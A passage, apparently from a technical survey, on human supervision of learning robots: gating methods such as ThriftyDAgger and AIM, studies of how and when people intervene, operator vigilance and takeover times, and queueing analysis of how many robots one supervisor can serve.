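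These averages cover only successful episodes, because Hoque and colleagues did not want the 175-step limit to distort them. This excludes 30 of LazyDAgger's 67 training episodes. Over all 10,000 steps, the two methods had almost the same number of takeovers, but ThriftyDAgger required more than four times as many human actions. By these totals, ThriftyDAgger places the greater burden on the human, however much effort a switch of control takes.

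It also completed twice as many tasks during training, 76 against 37. Per completed task, ThriftyDAgger places less burden on the supervisor than LazyDAgger once a round trip adds the equivalent of more than about 25 steps. Whether it saves human effort compared with LazyDAgger therefore depends heavily on how much the supervisor values tasks completed during training. The comparison with SafeDAgger is more stable, and the two methods break even on total burden when a round trip adds the equivalent of about 10 steps.

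The experiment also tested each method with only one set of thresholds. A stricter rule for returning control would have given LazyDAgger longer takeovers and more human data, so the results depend on the chosen thresholds as much as on the gates.

### Mistakes without doubt

SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger all compute their scores from the agent's own networks or from the data that trained them. If the agent is wrong and its estimates don't reflect the error, the human isn't asked to step in. SafeDAgger is the clearest example, because its classifier uses features that the policy network extracts from the image. If those features omit an obstacle, neither the classifier nor the policy can react to it.

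The training episodes give a rough idea of how often gates miss trouble. With HG-DAgger, where the person watched throughout, all 83 episodes of the ring task succeeded. When a gate decided when to call the person, 10 of 86 episodes failed with ThriftyDAgger, 25 of 73 with SafeDAgger and 30 of 67 with LazyDAgger. Some of these failures were probably not missed calls, but episodes that ran out of time after the gate had called the person. Block stacking shows the same pattern, with 1 failure in 125 episodes when the person watched throughout and 9 in 120 with ThriftyDAgger.

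ThriftyDAgger's novelty score protects against this. An estimate of success is reliable only near the states it was trained on, so in unfamiliar states the robot calls for help however high the estimate is. Without the novelty score, the finished policy failed in 8 of 20 attempts even though it could call for help. In its successful attempts it called about a quarter as often as the full version, so it was probably too optimistic in many of the failed ones. The version without risk failed in only 2 of 20. In block stacking, the full version succeeded without help in 52 of 100 attempts, compared with 8 for the version without novelty and 31 for the version without risk.

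With both scores, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts with human help. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence, and the test used the same task as the training. The novelty score also doesn't help against mistakes in familiar states, where five networks trained on overlapping data can all output the same wrong action.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives two examples from a driving simulator. In the first, the car in front suddenly turns right and the expert considers a takeover necessary, but the variance across the ensemble does not trigger a call to the expert. In the second, with a more proficient policy, the variance triggers a call on a curve that the policy handles well.

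A monitor that doesn't depend on the agent's estimates could catch some of these mistakes. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a separate AI model watched the robot's cameras and called another model to take over, at most three times per episode. At first the monitor reviewed the last 10 seconds, which was too short to recognise failures such as repeatedly missing the same grasp, so the window was extended to 30 seconds. This kind of monitor reacts to a visible lack of progress, which may be too late if the first mistake causes the damage.

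### Learning the supervisor's rule

Cai and colleagues propose AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism), a method for predicting when the supervisor would step in. For the first two episodes, the supervisor watches and intervenes, as in HG-DAgger. The program then goes through the states in which the supervisor acted. It scores the supervisor's action −1 and, if the policy's current proposal differs from that action by more than a set amount, scores the proposal +1. A network learns to reproduce these scores. A second training rule passes high scores back to the states that lead up to trouble, so that AIM can call the supervisor before a mistake happens. It does so when the policy's proposed action scores above the 95th percentile of the scores for the policy's proposals in stored states.

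As the policy improves, its proposals match the supervisor's in more of the stored states, so the scores fall. Cai and colleagues attribute the decline in calls they observed to these falling scores. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the program keeps recomputing the percentile that sets the threshold. If all scores fell by the same amount, the same share would remain above the threshold. Calls become rarer only if the states the policy now visits score lower than the older states in its store, which is plausible for a driver that gets into trouble less often.

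In the driving simulator, each method could use 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. AIM's policies succeeded in 82% of test drives, against 61% for HG-DAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger. Unlike the burden formula, this limit includes the time the expert spends watching. HG-DAgger reached it after 2,000 steps of driving, about 900 of them under the expert's control, while AIM's policy could drive for 7,700 steps because the expert was absent for most of them. This is a fair way to count human time, and much of the appeal of agent-gated supervision depends on counting it this way. ThriftyDAgger had even more driving time than AIM, so AIM's margin over it must come from AIM's choice of when to involve the expert.

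However, the expert was a trained network rather than a person. In the first two episodes, it intervened whenever its action differed from the policy's by more than a fixed amount. AIM computes its scores from the same comparison, so this rule was unusually easy for it to learn. People intervene for less regular reasons, so AIM's advantage may be smaller with them. AIM also has no examples of the kinds of mistakes that the supervisor has never corrected.

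### Calibrated gates

Several recent methods set their thresholds with *conformal prediction*, a statistical procedure that turns a sample of past scores into a limit with a known error rate. For example, if 999 past scores are sorted from low to high, a new score from the same source has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 950th.

Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, apply this to novelty. They score a state by its distance to the K-th nearest state the expert has already labelled, so the score doesn't depend on what the policy proposes there. They argue that disagreement within an ensemble can also be high where several actions are equally good, which leads to needless questions. The expert labels only the states above the threshold, and only after the episode ends, so the labels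 cannot prevent a failure during it. On simulated robot tasks, the method needed up to 65% fewer labels than earlier selective methods.

One method calculates its threshold for questions once, from the first policy's attempts, and keeps it. When the threshold was recalculated periodically, the rate of questions stayed roughly constant instead of falling as the data grew. ThriftyDAgger recomputes its thresholds after every training episode, so it probably has the same problem. Its finished policy called the human 1.35 times per successful episode, more than the average of 0.88 during training, although the takeovers were only about a third as long.

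The error rate in this method limits how often the learner asks, but it doesn't limit missed mistakes. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a gate that does. A person watches the robot's policy, possibly in simulation, and stops any run that looks unsafe. The stops define a warning region that contains at least a share 1 − ε of the states the person would call unsafe. This answers the objection more directly than novelty does, because a state can lie in the warning region no matter how confident the policy is. But the method needs bad runs to learn from, and in standard conformal prediction a 99% guarantee requires at least 99 recorded stops.

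These guarantees assume that new states come from the same source as the calibration sample. A learning agent violates that assumption as its policy changes, so Firouzkouhi and colleagues treat their guarantee as an idealised reference. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, recalibrate while the robot works. The robot places an interval around each action it predicts and calls the person when the interval becomes too wide. The interval then widens if the person's action falls outside it and narrows a little if the action falls inside. If the target is for one action in ten to fall outside, each widening is nine times as large as each narrowing, so the two balance at that rate.

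In one test, the person switched from wiping in a straight line to wiping in a zigzag. The recalibrated robot asked for help more often than one that relied on ensemble variance, and it learned the new movement faster. The guarantee holds only as a long-run average, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. The robot also adjusts its interval only when the person gives input, and a robot that is confident and wrong doesn't ask for any. Somebody still has to check on it from time to time and step in unprompted.

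### Whether help would help

A call for help can be wasted even when the agent is in trouble, if the person can't improve the situation. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a gate that accounts for this. It learned from 134 simulated exploration episodes to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a human intervened. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot exploring an outdoor site while also checking pictures of objects it had detected.

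A simple rule called for a human when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. It made 17.0 calls per ten-minute session, compared with 10.7 for the learned gate. With the simple rule, 47% of calls led to an intervention followed by progress, compared with 63% with the learned gate. Multiplying these averages suggests that the learned gate reduced useful calls only from about eight to seven per session, while reducing useless ones from about nine to four. The robot explored 678 square metres with the learned gate and 596 with the simple rule.

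In a third session the robot never called for help, and the participants had to notice trouble themselves. The study is therefore one of the few to compare human-gated and agent-gated supervision with real people and a real robot. The robot explored 569 square metres in that session, the least of the three, and participants reported the highest workload. Their second task probably explains much of this, since several found it hard to divide their attention. In the ring experiment, the person watching had nothing else to do, and no training episode failed.

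## When people intervene and how good their corrections are

In many of the experiments on gates, a program stood in for the supervisor and took over when the action it would have taken differed enough from the agent's. Real people behave differently. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded when people took control of a learning robot and what they did while in control. Both the timing and the quality of these takeovers differed from what most training methods assume.

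### Stalled progress

Eight participants, all familiar with steering robots remotely, each supervised a simulated arm as it practised three pick-and-place or assembly tasks by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for success. They watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and participants controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps.

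To judge these steps, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a strong reference policy for each task and used it to estimate values. V\*(s) is the value of state s if the reference policy acts from there, and Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the reference policy. Only success earns a reward, and later success counts for less, so a high value roughly means that few steps remain.

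People apparently let the robot try for a while and step in when it isn't making progress. Before a takeover, V\* had typically levelled off or fallen over a stretch of steps, for every participant and every task. People do not seem to react to single bad actions, because the ratio between the value of the robot's action and that of the reference policy's was nearly the same whether or not a person stepped in.

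The participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they had been told to do this, the finding partly reflects their instructions. Mistakes in the simulator also did no damage, and someone watching a real arm swing towards a glass would probably intervene without waiting to see whether the robot kept failing.

### What a correction is worth

The human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, compared with 50% expected by chance. The finding about timing makes these modest rates less surprising, because a person who takes over when the robot's action is no worse than usual has little room to improve on that one action.

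A takeover lasts many steps, so Teegavarapu and colleagues also scored whole stretches of human control. A score of 1 means approaching the goal as fast as the reference policy would, and a negative score means ending up further away. People scored below 1 in 83.0% of stretches and below zero in 30.1%. Some of the low-scoring behavior may be sensible by human standards. For example, someone who backs off to try a better grasp loses ground on this measure if the reference policy could have saved the first grasp.

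The same people did better when they demonstrated the task from the start. For each human action, the researchers divided the number of steps then needed to reach the goal by the number needed after the best action. This ratio averaged 1.91 for demonstrations and 3.16 for interventions, and it was higher for interventions for every participant. It is calculated as if the reference policy took over after a single human action, so 3.16 doesn't mean that people took three times as long as necessary. One poor move made 50 steps from the goal can hardly triple the remaining distance, so much of the 3.16 probably comes from actions taken close to the goal or from errors in the learned values. The finding that interventions were worse is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gap.

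People also solve tasks in their own way. A supervisor may grasp an object from the left while the robot is learning to grasp it from the right. Either works, but a robot that copies every correction can end up mixing the two.

Sometimes a correction isn't an attempt at the task, as when a supervisor in a hurry just pulls the robot out of danger. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how such corrections affect learning, using a real arm that had to pick up and move a sandbag. The operator either guided the arm back towards a good path or only steered it away from unsafe regions. With only the safety corrections, the success rate of a method that partly imitates corrections fell from 66% to 30%, while that of their own method fell from 68% to 52%. Their method treats a takeover as a preference, meaning evidence that the person's action was better than the one the robot proposed,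 and relies on that evidence less once the robot's current action has an equally high estimated value. The results suggest that a robot can still learn something from a retreat to safety, but that imitating one works poorly.

### A simulated supervisor that waits

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding about timing into a simple model of when a person intervenes:

P(takeover at step t) = α if V\*(s at t) − V\*(s at t − k) < δ, and β otherwise

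Here k is the number of steps over which the model measures progress, δ is the threshold, and α and β are two fixed probabilities. The best fit to the human data had k = 9 and δ = −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, the fitted model treats progress as stalled only if the value has dropped over nine steps.

On data not used to fit it, the model flagged 61% of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions. A rule based on the quality of the robot's single action flagged 45% of interventions, and 11% of its flags were correct. Random guessing scored 8% on both measures. Recent progress therefore predicts interventions better than the quality of a single action does, but it leaves most of their timing unexplained.

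The model is mainly meant to replace people when researchers compare training methods, and it did better at this. Four participants supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. The researchers ranked the methods by final success, then repeated the comparison with three simulated supervisors: one that followed the progress model, one that reacted to single actions, and one that intervened at random as often as people did. The progress model reproduced the human ranking exactly. A random ordering of six methods would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching it, but the human ranking comes from only four people, and some of the methods are closely related.

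The failures of the other two supervisors may matter more. The one that reacted to single actions favoured HG-DAgger, which copies corrections, while the random one favoured a different method. So the choice of artificial supervisor can change which method wins a comparison. This adds to the doubts about AIM's lead in the driving simulator.

### Rewards from the timing of a takeover

If people notice trouble more reliably than they fix it, the moment of a takeover may be more informative than the actions that follow. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. Their method gives the agent a reward of −1 for the step just before each takeover and 0 for every other step. Ordinary reinforcement learning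 then trains the agent to avoid takeovers.

This method was tested in simulation with supervisors who acted badly but judged well. Such a supervisor stepped in with 95% probability when a separate, better-informed estimate rated the supervisor's action better than the agent's by some margin, and with 5% probability otherwise. On a walking task where a good expert scores 100, a supervisor who could score only about 20 trained an agent that scored 103. HG-DAgger reached 12. When the supervisor stepped in at random moments, the new method reached only 19, so almost all the useful information was in the timing. With a supervisor who walked well, random timing did nearly as well as informed timing (107 against 109).

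The theory in the paper gives the same picture. Under its assumptions, the return that the agent loses compared with the best possible policy is at most

min(loss of the policy behind the person's judgement, loss of the person's own actions) + δε/(1 − γ)

where δ is the margin the person tolerates before stepping in, ε measures how often the agent departs from the person's policies, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Someone who can't do the task well can therefore still train an agent that does, provided that they recognise good behaviour. When Luo and colleagues made the judgement worse, the results became worse too.

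With a human operator and a real robot arm, the method learned to insert a peg with 1.5 mm of clearance in 20 minutes, with 100% success, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success. But with the four participants in the Q-OIL comparison, it failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. The timing of people's takeovers may explain this failure. If a supervisor waits until the agent stalls, the decisive mistake may have happened many steps earlier, and the penalized step may be harmless. Reinforcement learning can trace the penalty back to the mistake, but it needs more experience to do so.

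Teegavarapu and colleagues do nearly the opposite and reward the steps during a takeover. Done naively, this would backfire. Reinforcement learning also raises the value of whatever leads to a reward, so a robot that earns a bonus for being rescued learns to get into trouble. Their method, also called Q-OIL, therefore keeps two estimates of value. The first uses only the task's own reward. The second, which guides the policy, is trained towards

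task reward + bonus + γ · (first estimate of the next state)

The bonus makes the person's action attractive where the person took it, but it never enters the first estimate, so it can't spread back to the mistakes that came before it. Its influence fades as takeovers become rarer. In one test, a two-armed robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts after 17 takeovers in training, while a standard mix of imitation and reinforcement learning never completed the task after 36 takeovers. In simulation, Q-OIL's advantage was largest with poor supervisors, and copying was competitive when the supervisors were perfect.

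### What doing nothing means

HG-DAgger discards the steps in which the supervisor does not intervene, which are most of them. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses them. It assumes that the supervisor leaves the robot alone while they consider its behaviour good enough, and takes over as soon as they don't. The program learns a cost for each pair of state and action under three rules: steps well before a takeover must cost less than a threshold, steps just before it must cost more than that threshold, and during the takeover the supervisor's action must cost less than any alternative. A car learned to avoid collisions this way from about one minute of expert driving (a few hundred steps).

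The weak point is the assumption that people take over as soon as they dislike what the robot is doing. Anyone who waits until it stalls lets some behaviour they already dislike continue. The program allows for this by marking a stretch before the takeover as bad, but somebody has to choose how long that stretch is. If it is too short, bad steps count as approved, and if it is too long, the robot learns to avoid things it did well.

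Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, add the effort of stepping in. A person is more likely to grab the controls when the robot rushes towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one, because more is at stake. In their model,

P(takeover) = Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of intervening. The robot's action appears as an expectation because the person has to decide before seeing it. The program therefore learns two things together: a policy, and a model of what the person thinks the robot will do. If stepping in is easy, a supervisor who does nothing probably finds the robot's action nearly as good as their own. If it is hard, inaction is much weaker evidence.

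Ten people tested the model on a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. They intervened about 30% to 40% of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than always guessing "no takeover", and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. In a separate experiment with one operator, the policy reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current state. It can't represent a person who waits to see whether the robot will fail in a recoverable way, which is roughly what the Q-OIL participants seem to have done.

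### Correcting before the mistake

People might step in earlier if they could see what the agent is about to do. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, tried this with five students in a driving simulator. Once a second, the program drew the car's predicted path over the next ten steps, in red if it led to a collision. The students were told to intervene if the path looked unsafe, illegal or unlike what they wanted.

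After 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them under human control, the policy succeeded in 76% of test drives. The next-best method succeeded in 46% with 4,900 human-controlled steps, and ThriftyDAgger in 45% with 3,200. Expert Intervention Learning succeeded in only 1%, even though a human drove for 69% of the training, so its one-minute result doesn't carry over to every driving task.

When a person takes over early, the car never gets close to the obstacle, so it collects no examples of what to do there. Cai and colleagues fill this gap with guesses. At each step of a takeover, their program records that the person's action is better than the policy's, both in the current state and in the next four states the car would have reached. In tests with a simulated supervisor who took over early, a policy trained only to copy the supervisor's actions succeeded 42% of the time, and adding these preferences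 raised that to 81%. Looking further ahead gave worse results, because a turn of the wheel that is correct now may be wrong half a second later.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to real robots. The operator wears a headset that displays the gripper's planned path in the room, a second and a half ahead. During a takeover, the policy keeps making plans, but the robot doesn't execute them. The program pairs each rejected plan with what the robot did next from the same state, so it doesn't need estimates for states the robot never reached.

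They also separated the effect of correcting early from the effect of the training method. In the late condition, the operator had no headset and stepped in when an error occurred or seemed likely. Each success rate in the table is a percentage of 25 test attempts made after five episodes of correction. The mixed data came from three late episodes and two early ones.

| Task | Copying, late | Copying, early | Copying, mixed | Preferences, late | Preferences, early | Preferences, mixed |
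|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 56 | 16 |
| Fold a towel | 48 | 40 | 52 | 36 | 68 | 20 |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 24 | 28 | 36 | 24 | 52 | 0 |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20 | 36 | 60 | 16 | 40 | 12 |
| Average | 37 | 40 | 52 | 31 | 54 | 12 |

Correcting early made little difference on average when the robot learned by copying, but a large difference when it learned from preferences. Still, copying a mixture of late and early corrections did almost as well as the best preference training, and it needs no record of rejected plans. It is harder to explain why preference training collapsed on mixed data. Perhaps episodes with late and early corrections contradict each other, so that the program learns to prefer a movement in one and reject it in the other. Each success changes a result by four percentage points, so the smaller differences could easily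 be chance.

A robot that copies late corrections may start backing off and retrying when nothing is wrong, because those corrections begin with getting out of trouble. In 120 successful test attempts, policies that had copied late corrections made 214 unnecessary recoveries, compared with 21 for policies that had copied early ones. These counts leave out failed attempts, so they don't measure which policies cope better after a real mistake, where practice at recovering should help.

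An operator who takes over early prevents damage but doesn't find out whether the agent would have recovered by itself. Some rejected plans would have worked, yet they are still labeled as bad in the training data. An operator who waits learns more about the agent and gives it a recovery to learn from. Waiting is reasonable when a wrong step does little harm, as with a towel that can be folded again. It doesn't help when a catastrophe becomes visible only after it is too late to stop.

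### Awkward handovers

A person can take control almost at once with a steering wheel or a 3D mouse, but humanoid robots are much harder to take over. In *ROVE* (2026), a team from XPENG Robotics and three universities had operators control a humanoid's whole body and both hands through motion capture and a headset. When the robot was close to failing, a supervisor paused it, and the operator copied its pose as closely as possible before taking control. Even skilled operators then hesitated, pulled a hand back or took time to get used to the robot's position before they started to make real progress. The team calls this period the adaptation stage.

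Training the robot to copy whole takeovers, as in HG-DAgger, also made it hesitant. On both test tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, it did worse than it did with a policy trained on demonstrations alone.

The team's own method first learns to estimate how well an attempt is going, giving extra weight to the better outcomes in the data. It then trains the policy to favour actions that improve this estimate, whether the person or the robot took them. Over three rounds of attempts and corrections, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% with the toaster.

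When estimating value, the program counts each takeover as a failure of the robot and has to assign the penalty to some moment. Luo and colleagues put it just before the person steps in. *ROVE* puts it at the end of the adaptation stage, so that the operator's fumbling doesn't count as part of a good recovery. With other settings equal, this gave 13 successes in 20 attempts (65%) on the whiteboard, compared with 10 in 20 (50%) when the penalty came at the start of the takeover. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence with so few attempts.

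The burden formula includes only the time a switch takes, but on a humanoid the first steps after an awkward handover can also degrade the training data. This is another reason to prefer a few long takeovers, since a short one may end before the operator has finished adapting.

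## The supervisor's attention, with one agent and with many

An operator can start adapting to a humanoid's pose only after someone notices that the robot needs help. In human-gated supervision, a person has to notice this by continuously watching a robot that works most of the time, and people are not good at this.

### Watching, trusting and retaking control

In a classic 1948 experiment, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps for two hours. Now and then the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half hour and roughly one in four after that, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), argue that people tire because sustained watching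 is demanding, rather than because it is boring. People also miss rare signals more often than common ones, so a learning agent's mistakes become harder for its supervisor to catch as the agent makes fewer of them. The person who blocked catastrophes in the Atari experiment watched for four and a half hours, more than twice as long as Mackworth's volunteers.

Supervisors who stay alert may still look in the wrong place. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed decades of experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that people check an automated system too little when other tasks compete for their attention, but check it well when they have nothing else to do. This happens to both experts and novices, and simple practice does not prevent it. People also make two kinds of error with automated advice. They overlook a problem because no alarm went off, or they follow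 a wrong recommendation. The first error is a direct concern for agent-gated supervision, where supervisors can easily take silence from the gate to mean that all is well. Somebody who approves a software agent's requests all day risks the second.

The supervisor then has to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take over from an automated car. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, during which a car at 100 km/h covers 75 metres. The averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and less time if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. They also take longer when there is no emergency. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton,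 2017), a simulator study of 26 drivers without an emergency, found times between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Such measurements usually end when the driver first acts, which may be well before they understand the situation.

### Ten people and three robots

A supervisor with several agents to watch has to divide their attention. In a user study of ThriftyDAgger, which calls a person when a state looks unfamiliar or risky, Hoque and colleagues tested how this affects the choice between watching the agents and waiting for a call. Ten people aged 18 to 37, some with no experience of robotics, each supervised three simulated arms threading rings over pegs at the same time.

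With the three agent-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. They then switched screens, helped that robot and any others that had joined the queue in the meantime, and returned to the game. With HG-DAgger, they had no card game; they watched videos of all three robots and decided for themselves when to take over. Every participant tried all four methods in random order, for 350 steps per method. Each method took about ten minutes, except HG-DAgger, which took about thirteen because the simulator needed longer to draw three views.

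| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Steps each robot spent waiting | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | not reported | no card game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 38.4 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 37.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 25.8 | 33.0 |

Three robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, in which people watched all the robots and decided when to take over, even though people took over more often and steered for longer with HG-DAgger. This reverses the result with one robot, where a person who watched throughout never let a training episode fail. Participants found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots. The robots carried out more actions of their own with HG-DAgger than with any other method (834 in total), so they probably spent many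 of those steps failing while the participant was looking at another robot.

In the card game, the supervisor's gain from not having to watch was mostly free time. Excluding time spent steering, participants had about 260 seconds per session with ThriftyDAgger, 194 with LazyDAgger and 165 with SafeDAgger. On these averages, they found 7.6, 6.5 and 6.4 pairs per free minute, respectively. SafeDAgger interrupted them more than twice as often as LazyDAgger but hardly slowed their play between interruptions, so changing screens probably took little time here. However, they rated SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger as more frustrating and more mentally demanding than the other two, and complained that SafeDAgger repeatedly requested help in very similar states.

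The lead of 4.1 completed tasks is about twice the typical spread between participants, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The setting is a bigger problem, because ten minutes is too short for vigilance to decline much and every participant did the same simulated task. The simulator also paused until the participant pressed a key, so slow reactions did no harm, and a robot in the queue could wait safely. Participants using HG-DAgger had to follow the robots in a side pane, and a better display might have narrowed the gap.

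### How many agents one person can serve

Even in this small study, robots had to wait for the participant's help. With ThriftyDAgger, each robot spent 7% of its time waiting, although the participant was steering for only about half of the steps.

The usual measure of how many agents one person can serve is *fan-out*:

fan-out = (unattended time + service time) / service time

Unattended time is how long an agent works between calls, and service time is how long one call occupies the supervisor, including the switch in and out. If an agent works for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, fan-out is (27 + 3)/3 = 10. Each agent takes up a tenth of the supervisor's time, so ten agents take up all of it. If the supervisor needs another minute per call to work out what is going on, fan-out falls to 31/4, or less than eight. If the supervisor has to watch an agent continuously, its unattended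 time is zero and fan-out is one, even if the supervisor rarely intervenes.

In the user study, each robot worked alone for about 264 steps with ThriftyDAgger and was under human control for about 60. This gives a fan-out, the estimated number of robots one person can supervise, of 5.4, but robots already had to wait for the supervisor when there were only three.

Queues form before the limit because agents call at irregular times. The supervisor can handle ten agents without making any of them wait only if the calls come exactly three minutes apart and each takes exactly three minutes. In practice, two agents sometimes call at once and one has to wait, while at other times no agent needs help. The supervisor can't save that idle time for the next rush.

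Queueing theory puts numbers on this. Suppose that N agents call independently, that they wait until the supervisor has helped them, and that unattended and service times vary randomly around 27 and 3 minutes (following exponential distributions). The probability that n agents are waiting or receiving help is then proportional to

N! / (N − n)! · (3/27)ⁿ

From this one can work out how busy the supervisor is and how long an average call waits:

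| Agents | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 1.6 minutes |
| 7 | 64% | 2.9 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 6.1 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 16 minutes |

With ten agents, the supervisor is free for a sixth of the day, but the average call for help still waits twice as long as the supervisor takes to handle it. Whether the wait matters depends on the agent. A towel-folding robot loses six minutes of work, but an agent that can't stop safely needs help within seconds, and one supervisor may be unable to cover even five agents of that kind.

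The table assumes that agents need help independently of one another. If all ten call at the same moment, the average wait is 13.5 minutes and the last agent waits 27. If the cause persists, the first agents may rejoin the queue before the last gets help. Learning agents that share a policy are especially prone to calling at the same time, because they are likely to fail in the same situations. Staffing for the average load gives little protection against simultaneous calls.

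### Allocating supervisors to a fleet

A queue in order of arrival also doesn't account for which agent needs help most. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats this as an allocation problem. At every step, a program must decide which of M human supervisors helps which of N robots, where N is much larger than M. All the robots run the same policy, which learns from every takeover, so an hour spent with one robot can help the whole fleet.

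They measure success by the *return on human effort*:

(M/N) · total reward / (1 + total human time)

The total reward covers all robots and all steps, human time is the time people spend helping, and the 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps. The factor M/N turns this, in effect, into reward per robot divided by helping time per supervisor. If a company hires more people and they sit idle, the score therefore goes up even though the reward and the helping time stay the same. This makes the measure better for comparing allocation rules with the same staff than for deciding how many people to employ.

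Fleet-DAgger gives each robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum number of steps, so that supervisors don't keep switching. In the version that Hoque and colleagues recommend, robots that have fallen over or got stuck come first, because they make no progress until somebody resets them. Next come robots whose policy is uncertain, and then robots that are likely to get stuck, according to a learned estimate. For an initial period, however, fallen or stuck robots get no help, because they would probably fail again soon after a reset and the supervisor's time is better spent teaching.

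The main tests ran for 10,000 steps with 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. In all three, the robots completed more tasks during training under the recommended rule than under any alternative, and the return on human effort was up to 8.8 times higher. However, the supervisors were trained programs, and in the simulations they moved between robots without losing time and understood each robot's situation at once. The tests therefore leave out much of what makes supervising several robots hard for people.

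The recommended rule did less well in a second test. After training, Hoque and colleagues let the learned policies run for another 10,000 steps with no help except resets. On the hand task, a policy trained with randomly assigned supervisors completed 7,360 tasks, compared with 6,033 for the recommended rule and 3,032 for a rule based mainly on uncertainty. On the two-legged task, random assignment came close to the recommended rule (746 against 771). The amount of human time was roughly equal by design. So the rule clearly helps to keep a fleet productive while it learns, but the evidence that it picks the most instructive moments for human help is weaker. Perhaps random help covers a wider variety of states.

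Adding supervisors helps up to a point. On the two-legged task, a single supervisor for 100 robots did nothing but reset them, and they still fell faster than one supervisor could pick them up. More supervisors helped, but 25 and 50 achieved almost the same results. On the hand task, having more than five supervisors made little visible difference.

Long takeovers also look worse in a fleet than with one robot. In these simulations, a minimum takeover length of five steps gave the best return on human effort, and minimums of 20 steps or more reduced it. While a supervisor stays with one robot, others stand idle, and the later steps of a long takeover teach the policy little that ordinary demonstrations would not. But switching between robots took no time in the simulations, so the best minimum for real people is probably longer than five steps.

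Hoque and colleagues also tried the method on four real robot arms, at two sites half a mile apart. Each arm pushed a small cube to a target by choosing one of four directions. Two of the researchers supervised, steering the arms over the internet and putting cubes back by hand when they ended up out of reach. In three trials of 250 steps, the recommended rule again did best, but only by a small margin. The researchers suggest the margin was small partly because a person picks arbitrarily among equally good pushes, which makes the robot uncertain and leads to needless calls for help.

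### Supervisors who disagree

Two supervisors can make this worse, even if both are right. Suppose one always pushes the cube clockwise around an obstacle and the other anticlockwise. A network that learns a single best action may average the two and push the cube straight into the obstacle.

*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) avoids the averaging by training a network to score actions instead of outputting a single action. The score E(s, a), called energy, is low for actions that resemble what people did in state s. Both directions can therefore have low energy while the push into the obstacle has high energy. The robot then searches for an action with low energy.

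This also changes how the robot decides that it needs help. Because ensemble variance can be high where several actions are equally good, Datta and colleagues instead train two networks, with energies E₁ and E₂, and compare their whole range of preferences:

disagreement = average of (E₂ − E₁) over actions the first network favours + average of (E₁ − E₂) over actions the second favours

The disagreement between the two networks is close to zero if both give high scores to left and right. It becomes large when one network gives high scores to actions that the other scores low, which tends to happen in states that no supervisor has demonstrated.

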